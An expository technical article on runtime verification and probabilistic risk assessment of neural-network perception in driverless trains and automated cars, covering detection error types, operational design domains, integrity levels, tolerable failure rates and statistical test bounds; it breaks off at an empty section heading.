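# Runtime verification and probabilistic risk assessment of deep-learning perception in safety-critical systems

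## What has to be shown about a perception network

Cars, trains and aircraft increasingly rely on deep neural networks to interpret camera images. A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets these values by fitting them to labelled examples. When a network has to recognise a person on the road or a tree across the track, a wrong answer can kill someone, so before the vehicle enters service somebody has to show that wrong answers will be rare enough. Two sets of methods can help. Runtime verification, like the less strict runtime monitoring, checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often components fail and how their failures affect the whole vehicle.

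### Inputs, outputs and errors

The perception component turns sensor data into statements about the system's surroundings. In the standard modular design for automated cars, which *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) takes as its starting point, the component receives camera images and passes its results to a planning module. The form of the results depends on the task. In classification, the network gives the whole image one label, such as "obstacle" or "no obstacle". In object detection, it returns a list of detections, each with a rectangular box, a class label and a confidence score, and the component drops any that score below a threshold set by developers. In segmentation, the network labels each pixel. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mask in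 which a pixel has the value 1 if it belongs to the railway track and 0 otherwise.

Whether a detection counts as correct is partly a matter of convention. The usual method compares the predicted box $A$ with the box $B$ that marks the real object in the labelled data, and computes their intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A detector's error rate means little without the IoU threshold used to count errors. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and the network draws a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the IoU is 0.6. Most applications require 0.5, so the box passes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) requires 0.7 for a network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, because the system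 calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway lies in the image. The same box would be an error under that threshold.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, sorts errors into six types. A miss is a failure to report an object that is present. A false detection is a report of an object where there is only background (an IoU of at most 0.1 with any real object). A wrong-class error is a well-placed box with the wrong label, and a misplaced box has the right label but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. The other two types are a box that is both misplaced and mislabelled, and a duplicate of a detection already made.

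Some of these errors are much more serious than others. If a train brakes for any large object, it doesn't matter whether the network mistakes a cow for a car. A bounding box that sits a little too far to the side could be much worse, since it may put the cow on the neighbouring track. Mean average precision, the usual summary score for detectors, combines all six error types into one number. Bolya and colleagues built their toolbox because that number doesn't show which type a given network is prone to.

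### Why ordinary software verification does not fit

In conventional safety engineering, developers specify what the software must do, refine the specification into a design and then into code, and check each step against the one before. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines how much of the software part of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, still applies when the software is a trained network. The first obstacle it identifies, which it credits to earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, is that nobody can completely specify what it is to recognise a pedestrian. People grasp such categories partly through rules and partly through examples. A training set cannot replace the missing specification, because it is a finite list of cases, while a specification covers every input of a certain kind, including those nobody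 has collected.

Partial specifications do exist. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A developer can use this rule to filter out some false detections, but it doesn't help with pedestrians the network misses.

The second obstacle is that people cannot read a network's parameters the way they read code. Salay and Czarnecki estimated the effect by counting which of the standard's recommended methods still apply, giving more weight to the more strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A perception network has both problems. Code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests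 runs, is also nearly uninformative, for a related reason. A typical network performs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a handful of images will run nearly all of the code.

Then there is the nature of the failures. A relay wears out, and engineers can describe its failure as a random event with a certain rate per hour. A trained network does not wear out. If it misses a grey boulder in one particular image today, it will miss the boulder in the identical image tomorrow, and so will every copy of the network in the fleet. Engineers call such failures systematic. It still makes sense to give them a probability, but the chance lies in which situations the vehicle happens to meet. If $q(s)$ is the frequency of situation $s$ in actual use, and $e(s)$ is 1 where the network fails and 0 where it does not, the failure probability is

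$$p = \sum_s q(s)\,e(s).$$

The frequencies $q(s)$ make up the operational profile. If a network misses every obstacle in dense fog and none otherwise, $p$ is 0.01 on a line where 1% of encounters with obstacles happen in dense fog, and 0.05 on a line where 5% do, even though the network is the same. The traditional remedy of fitting a second unit is also weaker against systematic failures, because two copies of one network given the same scene will mostly fail together. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults.

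Ordinary training does not guarantee that a detection's confidence score is the probability that the detection is correct. If it were, about 950 of 1,000 detections with a score near 0.95 would be correct. Pavlitska and colleagues list high confidence in physically impossible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, among the known limitations of these networks, and a false detection can score higher than a correct one. The score is even less useful for misses, because an object the network has not reported has no score.

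### Distributional shift and the operational design domain

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a network receives in operation and its training data. Dario and colleagues distinguish two main types. In a covariate shift, the scene has the same kind of content but looks different because of weather, lighting or a new camera. In a semantic shift, the content is new, either because the scene contains a kind of object absent from the training data or because familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar arrangement.

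Shift is the main reason good test results mislead. Developers commonly train a network on part of their collected images and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same places, cameras and seasons, so the test does not measure how the network performs under other conditions. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, cites a medical case in which polyp-detection networks found significantly fewer polyps after a change of hospital or lighting, even though the developers had used training methods meant to prevent this. However, a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one, so shift is not the same as failure.

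Engineers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions (place, weather, light, speed) in which the system is meant to work. The idea comes from automated driving. Aviation has adopted it, and a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, defines it for rail. The runway detector has a fairly precise ODD: clear daylight without fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone that extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the approach and 4 degrees to either side.

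Training data can easily fall outside the stated ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against the cone and found only 7,868, about 64%, inside it. An ODD states the only conditions to which a claimed failure rate applies. It does not guarantee that the network will be correct under those conditions.

### Testing, proving and watching

Four activities in this field have overlapping names. The simplest is testing before release, in which engineers run the network on labelled images and count the errors. The resulting estimate of the error rate is valid for the mix of images in the test.

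Formal verification of the network aims at proof. A tool takes the network as a mathematical object and tries to show that some property holds for every input in a given set. The typical property is local robustness, which Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, write as a certificate $c$ for one input $x$:

$$\forall \delta,\quad \|\delta\| < c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x+\delta)$$

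Here $f$ is the network and $\delta$ a disturbance of the image. The certificate guarantees that no disturbance smaller than $c$ changes the network's answer. It does not guarantee that the answer was right, and it covers only the neighbourhood of a single image. Research is active, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams whose tools competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the techniques of that time could handle only networks of modest size. Better tools can handle larger networks, but they cannot remove the other difficulty that *Certified Control* (2021) raises, which is that perception has no clear specification to verify the network against.

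Runtime verification in the strict sense checks only the current execution of a system, rather than proving properties of all its possible behaviours. A tool turns a correctness property $\varphi$, written in a formal language, into a monitor, typically an automaton that reads the system's events one by one. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) formally defines the monitor's task as deciding whether the observed execution $\sigma$ belongs to $\|\varphi\|$, the set of executions that satisfy the property. A suitable property for a train would be "whenever the perception component reports an obstacle, a brake command follows within half a second". The monitor can check this property because it observes both the report and the command.

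The most important property is that whenever there is an obstacle, the perception component reports it. No monitor can check this in the same way, because it would have to determine whether there is an obstacle. If it had a reliable way to do that, the train could use that method instead of the network.

Most of the literature on neural networks therefore describes a looser practice. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues still call it "runtime verification", but they say that violations in a deep learning system generally cannot be characterised precisely, so their monitor tracks surrogates, such as how unusual the input is. Others call it runtime monitoring, but *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) treats the two terms as synonyms, which blurs the distinction. The looser practice is widespread, and Naveed, Barnett and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on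 it in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025).

A monitor in the strict sense gives a correct verdict on its property, provided that it observes the events correctly. A runtime monitor in the looser sense estimates whether the perception component's output can be trusted, so it can leave an error undetected or raise a false alarm over a correct output. After an alarm, the system needs a fallback, such as braking, switching to another sensor or handing over to a human.

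### Frames, demands and hours

Failure probabilities are given in three units, and confusing them can change a result by many orders of magnitude. A probability per frame applies to a single image. If the network misses the obstacle in 2 of every 100 images that contain one, its probability of a miss per frame is 0.02. A probability per demand applies to each occasion when the component must work. For an obstacle detector, a demand is one whole encounter with an obstacle, from the moment it comes into view until it is too late to brake. A rate per hour counts events over operating time, and the hazard rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour.

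It is easy to underestimate the probability of failure per demand when deriving it from the miss probability per frame. Suppose the camera delivers 10 frames a second, the obstacle is in view for 3 seconds, and the probability of missing it in any one frame is 0.02. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all 30 would be $0.02^{30}$, or about $10^{-51}$. This figure is not credible, because the frames show nearly the same scene and the failure is systematic, so whatever caused the miss in the first frame will probably still be there in the last. The true probability per demand could be close to 0.02.

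The hazard rate per hour is the hourly demand rate times the probability of failure per demand. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that their train meets an obstacle or a period of degraded sensor data twice in 24 hours. With an illustrative failure probability of $10^{-3}$ per demand, the hazard rate would be $\tfrac{2}{24} \times 10^{-3} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about 12,000 hours.

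Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. At the same hazard rate, a passenger train carries more risk than a freight train because a collision endangers more people. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case might claim that a train detects obstacles reliably enough on a certain line in daylight, and support this with test results, records of the monitor's performance and a list of assumptions, including the demand rate.

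### A freight train without a driver

The running example here is a low-speed freight train analysed by Gleirscher and colleagues. It travels at no more than 120 km/h and at grade of automation 4, the highest, with no driver or other staff on board. Driverless trains have run for decades in closed systems such as airport people movers, where platform doors and secured tracks keep obstacles away, but this train uses the ordinary open network. Signalling equipment along the line sets how far it may go, as for any other train, but gives no warning of a fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing. To detect such obstacles, the train has forward cameras and an obstacle detection module, which reports "obstacle" or "no obstacle" to the train's control system. The hazard to be analysed is that the module reports no obstacle when one is present.

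Engineers can specify, build and certify the train's reaction to a reported obstacle by established methods, so almost all the difficulty is in the perception component. Solutions developed for road vehicles cannot be reused unchanged, because a train has to detect obstacles at different distances than a road vehicle does and must also work out whether an object is on its own track. Developers also cannot list every object that might lie on the track. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* that generic object detectors do not have enough classes to cover all the possibilities, and that images of objects on railway tracks are hard to find. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, wrote in 2026 that railways apply AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, so the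 example is still ahead of current practice.

The engineers of such a train begin with a target, the tolerable hazard rate for missed obstacles, because without one they cannot judge whether a test result is good enough. They test the network before release to estimate its error rate, and add a runtime monitor and a fallback for situations the tests did not cover. Because the monitor also makes errors, they have to measure whether it makes the train safer or mostly stops it for no reason. Once the train is running, they estimate accuracy and risk again from unlabeled operating data. They then combine the figures for cameras, networks, monitors and fallback into a hazard rate for the whole system and compare it with the target. Finally, they have to defend each of these numbers, and the assumptions behind it, to an independent assessor in a safety case.

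## Setting a tolerable failure rate

Engineers derive a neural network's tolerable failure rate from a limit on how often the vehicle may cause harm. They identify the hazard, work out which failures can cause it, estimate how often the vehicle depends on the network, and divide the limit by that estimate. Mistakes usually come from guessed inputs or confused units rather than from the division.

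### From a hazard to a limit per demand

Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable hazard rate for a missed obstacle on the freight train at $10^{-7}$ per hour. At that rate, a single train running continuously would have one dangerous miss in about 1,140 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have one roughly every 14 months. The figure is not official, because the European railway standards do not yet cover driverless operation on open lines. It comes from earlier research and reflects the smaller number of people at risk in a freight train collision. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the eventual official limit to be no stricter. If it is stricter, every number derived from the current rate tightens in proportion.

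The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the hazard and works down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An AND gate joins events that must all happen together, and their probabilities multiply if the events are independent. The train's obstacle detection module has two channels, each with its own camera and image-processing software, and a voter that compares their results. In the fault tree, the hazard occurs if the channels disagree and the voter mishandles the disagreement, or if both channels fail at once. The lower levels show that a channel can fail because of a hardware fault, fog or snow that spoils the images, or a type of obstacle that the software does not detect.

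All of these causes share one limit on the failure rate, so the perception component cannot automatically use all of it. In this case it can use nearly all of it, because Gleirscher and colleagues found that sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result.

The last input is the demand rate. At two demands in 24 hours, the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous miss per demand is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{10^{-7}}{2/24} = 1.2 \times 10^{-6},$$

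or about 1.2 in a million. Gleirscher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, judging by published results, neither neural networks nor conventional image processing had a failure probability below 0.02. That is some 17,000 times too high, which is why their design combines several channels.

The demand rate usually gets too little scrutiny. Gleirscher and colleagues give no source for their rate of two obstacles a day. If the train met only one obstacle a month, the limit would be $7.2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 60 times looser. An operator who underestimates the demand rate will therefore accept a network that fails too often for the line, and testing the network will not reveal the mistake.

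### Integrity levels

Engineers often express such targets as a safety integrity level (SIL). The levels come from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) gives the bands as follows.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
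|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |

The per-demand column is for functions that have to act no more than about once a year, and the hourly column is for those that act more often. The two agree at the boundary, since a failure probability of $10^{-3}$ at one demand a year (8,760 hours) is about $10^{-7}$ per hour. The train has two demands a day, so the hourly column applies, and its limit is at the upper edge of SIL 3. Someone who looked up $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ in the per-demand column would wrongly conclude that the train needed something better than SIL 4.

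A level also determines how developers must work. As Werling and colleagues note, there is no broadly accepted statistical way to establish software reliability, so the standards assign development methods to each level, with more demanding ones at higher levels. A "SIL 3 component" is therefore one whose developers followed the SIL 3 methods, not necessarily one whose failure rate has been measured. Relying on development methods in place of measurement has a long track record for ordinary software, but it is much weaker for a neural network, which can still miss some obstacles even when carefully developed. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's guidance on AI, does not even vary its recommended methods by integrity level.

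Cars have their own scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for exposure (how often the situation arises), severity (how badly people could be hurt) and controllability (whether the driver or other road users could still prevent the accident), then look up the ASIL in a table. Werling and colleagues assign ASIL D to a lane-keeping system that could steer out of the lane with extreme force, because no driver could hold the wheel against it. If a simple limiter caps the force, the driver can probably correct the steering, and the hazard usually falls below A.

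ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for random hardware failures, but *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the standard states neither the acceptable risk behind the ASIL table nor how much each level must reduce the risk. An engineer therefore cannot derive an acceptable miss rate from an ASIL and has to calculate it separately.

### From a perception error to an injury

The train's target counts missed obstacles, whether or not anyone is hurt. Targets for cars usually count injuries or deaths, which adds some steps to the calculation. Werling and colleagues describe the method that BMW used for its first Level 3 system, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. For short-lived situations their formula is

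$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_s \cdot p_b \cdot p_c \cdot p_i .$$

Here $\lambda_s$ is the number of times per hour the car meets the situation, $p_b$ the probability that it then behaves dangerously (for example, by not braking), $p_c$ the probability that this behaviour causes a collision, and $p_i$ the probability that the collision causes an injury of a given severity. BMW can estimate $\lambda_s$ from its customers' cars, $p_c$ from simulations, and $p_i$ from accident statistics and crash simulations. For prolonged situations, such as following a lorry, the share of driving time spent in the situation and the hourly rate of dangerous behaviour replace $\lambda_s$ and $p_b$.

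Their worked example, with figures chosen for illustration, is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The car in front steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to brake. This happens once in 50 hours, so $\lambda_s = 0.02$ per hour. Without braking a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would cause $2 \times 10^{-3}$ deaths per hour. Werling and colleagues allow this situation $10^{-9}$, which gives

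$$p_b = \frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 1.0 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The car cannot brake for a vehicle it has not detected, so perception must fail less than once in two million encounters. The same hazard is rated only ASIL B, the second-lowest level, because the situation is fairly rare. Anyone who relied on the ASIL alone would badly underestimate how reliable the sensors must be.

Some hazards are rare enough that they need no such requirement. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree will fall into the gap between the automated car and the one ahead $6 \times 10^{-9}$ times per hour. Even if the car never reacted, this would cause only $6 \times 10^{-10}$ severe injuries per hour, so they accept the risk. In a third example, automatic lane changing, the sensors could not plausibly meet the calculated limit, so Werling and colleagues advise leaving the function out.

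Multiplying averages in this way can give the wrong result when one condition affects several factors. Higher speed, for example, makes a collision both harder to avoid and more likely to kill. Werling and colleagues recommend either using pessimistic values or doing a separate calculation for each range of conditions. The first factor, $\lambda_s$, can also be inaccurate because the situations a car meets depend partly on the car, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) observes. A car that leaves short gaps will have to brake hard more often than the human-driven fleet from which the engineers took $\lambda_s$.

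### Why a rate per frame cannot simply become a rate per hour

Tests of perception networks usually produce error rates per image, and converting these directly into system failure rates can be misleading. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) provides a good example. It is mainly about a runtime monitor built from fuzzy rules, but it also calculates how often an automated car would hit a stopped car ahead because its object detector missed it.

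The calculation has three factors. At 40 km/h and 10 frames a second, the car moves 1.1 metres between frames. If there is a stopped car every 500 metres, it meets 0.0022 new ones per frame. The second factor, 0.23, is the detector's rate of hazardous misses per image, with an allowance for sampling error. It comes from a publicly available detector run on a public set of street images, and leaves out conditions in which the detector was known to be unreliable. Finally, Salvi and colleagues assume pessimistically that every such miss ends in a crash, which makes the third factor 1.0. The product is

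$$0.0022 \times 0.23 \times 1.0 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{per frame}.$$

Salvi and colleagues do not convert their per-frame figure to an hourly rate. But most limits for vehicles are per hour, so a reader may well multiply by the 36,000 frames in an hour and get about 18 crashes an hour. At 40 km/h the car passes 80 stopped cars in an hour, and 18 is 23% of 80, so the conversion treats a miss in one image as a failure to notice the stopped car at all.

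The system that Salvi and colleagues describe tolerates more misses. A tracker keeps objects from earlier frames and drops one only after 9 misses in a row, and it takes another 5 misses to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the stopped car in 14 successive frames, or for 1.4 seconds. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing the car in 14 given frames would be $0.23^{14}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$, and 80 encounters an hour would lead to about $10^{-7}$ crashes an hour.

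The two crash rates calculated from the same error rate per image differ by a factor of about 200 million. The first would be right if the detector either saw a given stopped car in every frame or missed it in every frame. The second would be right if the result in each frame were independent of the others. Real detectors are somewhere in between, because successive frames are similar but not identical. Tests on unrelated images can't show where. Engineers need recordings of whole encounters, so that they can count the share in which the detector misses the object for long enough to matter. That share is a probability per demand, which, unlike the error rate per image, can be converted to an hourly rate.

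### Hazardous and harmless errors

The 14-frame rule separates errors by duration. A miss lasting a tenth of a second makes no difference to a car whose tracker keeps tracking the object during the miss.

Whether a miss is hazardous also depends on its relevance to the driving task. Salvi and colleagues count a miss as hazardous only if the missed car is inside a region of interest in front of the vehicle. A missed car in a side street lowers the detector's benchmark score but does not affect braking. On the railway, the equivalent test is whether the object is on the train's track or close enough for the train to hit it. The result depends on the train's route through the next set of points as well as on the image.

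Distance is the hardest criterion to treat as pass or fail. A car travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. If its detector misses an obstacle at 100 metres but reports it at 80, the delay does no harm. If the detector reports it only at 15 metres, the car still hits the obstacle, but at about 36 km/h. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor first locates the object accurately enough, and use it to estimate impact speed and likely injury, rather than classifying each encounter as a detection or a failure. A pass mark at a fixed distance would count every late detection as a complete miss and overstate the risk.

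Separating harmless errors from dangerous ones is necessary, but it also lets developers improve their figures without improving the network. Each rule for excluding harmless errors lowers the measured failure rate, and whether an error is harmless depends on the rest of the vehicle. If an update shortens the tracker's memory from 9 frames to 4, or the operator raises the speed limit, errors that used to be harmless become dangerous even though the network has not changed. It is safer to set the rules before the test and to recalculate the failure rate whenever the tracker, the brakes or the permitted speed change.

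False detections also need a tolerable rate, set under a separate hazard. A train that brakes unnecessarily mostly loses time, but a car that does so on a motorway may be hit from behind. Werling and colleagues therefore set a separate requirement against unnecessary hard braking. This requirement conflicts with the limit on missed detections, because a detector that reports objects more readily will miss fewer of them but produce more false detections.

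### Choosing the limit for the whole vehicle

All of these calculations start from a chosen limit. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes absolute notions of safety, which assume no risk, from relative ones, which include a criterion for how much risk is acceptable. No perception network could satisfy an absolute notion, so in practice the choice is between relative criteria.

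The simplest criterion is a fixed rate. A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's research centre, confirms that the regulation prescribes no particular criterion and that a manufacturer might count deaths per kilometre or per trip. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, left the footnote unchanged.

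An hourly limit allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre than fast ones, because they expose people to risk for longer on the same trip. At $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, the limit is $10^{-8}$ per kilometre for a shuttle that averages 10 km/h and $10^{-9}$ for a coach at 100 km/h. This $10^{-7}$ is also not comparable with the train's, because the EU figure is a rate of deaths for the whole vehicle in all situations, while the train's is a rate of missed obstacles, most of which might kill nobody.

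A second criterion is that the automated vehicle should do better than human drivers. The EU regulation itself defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Werling and colleagues call their version a positive risk balance and require, for each level of injury,

$$k_s \cdot \lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}},$$

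where $k_s$ is a safety factor greater than 1. In their illustration, human drivers in traffic jams cause 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight ones in $10^9$ hours. The system must then stay below $10^{-8}$ deaths per hour and below $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ injuries per hour that are severe or fatal, in each case divided by $k_s$. If those figures were real, a car that only just met the EU's indicative value would be ten times as deadly as the human drivers around it.

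Such a comparison depends on the human baseline. Few people die in slow traffic jams, so measuring a jam assistant against all human driving would make it look far safer than it is. Werling and colleagues also leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. This biases the comparison in the system's favour unless the human figures leave out the same kind of collision. In comments on draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to using the present accident record as a standard. It asked for stricter criteria because the EU aims to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030, and it wanted serious injuries counted alongside deaths.

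A third approach, the quantitative risk norm, sets a maximum frequency for each class of accident. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses classes based on impact speed, each with a minimum average time between accidents. Dividing the average time between encounters by that minimum gives the highest acceptable probability of an impact per encounter. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in its path every 10 hours. If the norm allows one high-speed impact in $10^9$ hours and one low-speed impact in $10^7$, the limits are $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ per encounter.

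These approaches can be combined, and a manufacturer could well derive the budgets from human accident statistics. Separate budgets for each level of injury severity are the most useful for developers of a perception component, because a late detection often turns a high-speed impact into a low-speed one, and the budgets reflect that reduction in severity. They also prevent a large reduction in bruises from hiding an increase in deaths, as it could in a single total for all injuries.

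### Who bears the remaining risk

None of these criteria depends on who gets hurt. Suppose that over the same number of hours, human drivers would kill six vehicle occupants and four pedestrians, while automated cars would kill one occupant and seven pedestrians. The automated cars would pass because total deaths fall from ten to eight, even though the risk to pedestrians rises by 75%. Risk could also be uneven within a group. A network trained on few examples of wheelchair users might miss them far more often than other pedestrians, but they are too small a share of all encounters for this to show in the average.

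One reply is that only the total number of deaths matters. Two fewer people die, and holding the cars back for a fairer distribution would mean more deaths. This argument has some merit when the only alternative is no automated cars. Usually, though, the developers could collect more images of the people the network misses, or lower the speed where there are many pedestrians, and they have little reason to do either if they are judged only on the average.

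The EU regulation's protections for vulnerable people concern what the vehicle does in an emergency. The system must not weigh lives by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, or put people inside the vehicle before those outside, and its avoidance strategy should take the vulnerability of road users into account. A failure to detect a wheelchair user involves no such weighing, and the regulation defines unreasonable risk by the overall level for occupants and other road users together.

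The more convincing answer is to apply the criterion to each group separately and require that none be worse off than with human drivers. The formulas stay the same, with an encounter rate and a failure probability for each group. Evidence for each group is hard to get, however. Accident statistics may not record who was using a wheelchair, and a test fleet that encounters thousands of pedestrians may encounter only a handful of wheelchair users, too few to support a claim of one failure in a million. Staged tests can partly make up for this by showing whether the network misses one group more often than another under the same conditions, which takes far fewer encounters than proving a very low failure rate for each group.

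## Estimating the failure rate by testing before release

The train's engineers need evidence that the perception component stays below the limit of 1.2 dangerous misses per million demands. The direct way is to expose the component to many encounters with obstacles and count its failures. The statistics are simple, but a limit this low requires millions of encounters, far more than anyone can stage. More elaborate methods need fewer tests because they make extra assumptions, so their results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

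### A test without failures

Suppose the component fails on each demand with an unknown probability $p$, and the demands are independent. It then gets through $n$ demands without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, such a clean result would be very unlikely, so a clean result lets engineers rule out large values. At 95% confidence, they rule out every $p$ for which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

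$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For the train, $3/n$ must be at most $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the component must handle about 2.5 million independent demands without a miss. At two demands a day, this would take one train about 3,400 years and a fleet of 1,000 trains about 3.4 years.

A component that meets the limit may still fail the test. If its failure probability is exactly at the limit, it has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. If the probability is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need either a component whose failure probability is well below the limit or a test plan that permits some failures.

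The version with failures uses the same reasoning. After $k$ failures in $n$ demands, the upper bound $p_U$ is the value at which $k$ or fewer failures would have had a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. When failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same bound, which is a fixed number divided by $n$.

| Failures in the test | Upper bound on $p$ (95%) | Demands needed for the train's limit |
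|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.00/n$ | 2.5 million |
| 1 | $4.74/n$ | 4.0 million |
| 2 | $6.30/n$ | 5.2 million |
| 4 | $9.15/n$ | 7.6 million |
| 10 | $16.96/n$ | 14.1 million |

Engineers have to choose $n$ and the permitted number of failures before testing starts. If they extend the test after each failure until the component passes, the chance of accepting a bad component rises above 5%.

The same table also applies to other components. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor in an automated car. The monitor intervened needlessly twice and let two unsafe manoeuvres through. With two dangerous failures, the bound is $6.30/50{,}000$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ per decision.

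### The mileage argument for cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to whole vehicles. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

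That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Reported injuries are more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to support the corresponding claim.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before its release. Cars already in service accumulate miles much faster, but those miles come too late to justify releasing the cars.

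The calculation assumes that the cars, roads and traffic never change, which may be unrealistic. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends it because this assumption is so favourable, arguing that if a safety claim fails even under the most favourable assumptions, there is no need to argue about less favourable ones. The calculation is therefore more useful for exposing weak safety claims than for supporting strong ones.

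Werling and colleagues call the need for so much driving the "Approval Trap", and BMW's way out is to test the parts separately. In their illustration, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Engineers record 1,000 encounters, in which the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. A Bayesian estimate that starts with all failure probabilities equally likely gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two sensors miss together, which has a probability of about

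$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 3}{1002^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to give the same estimate. Estimating from the individual sensors takes fewer tests only because it assumes that they fail independently. If two sensors fail at once in one encounter in 1,000, the true probability of failure is about 90 times higher than the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters could easily include no such case.

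### What breaks the bound

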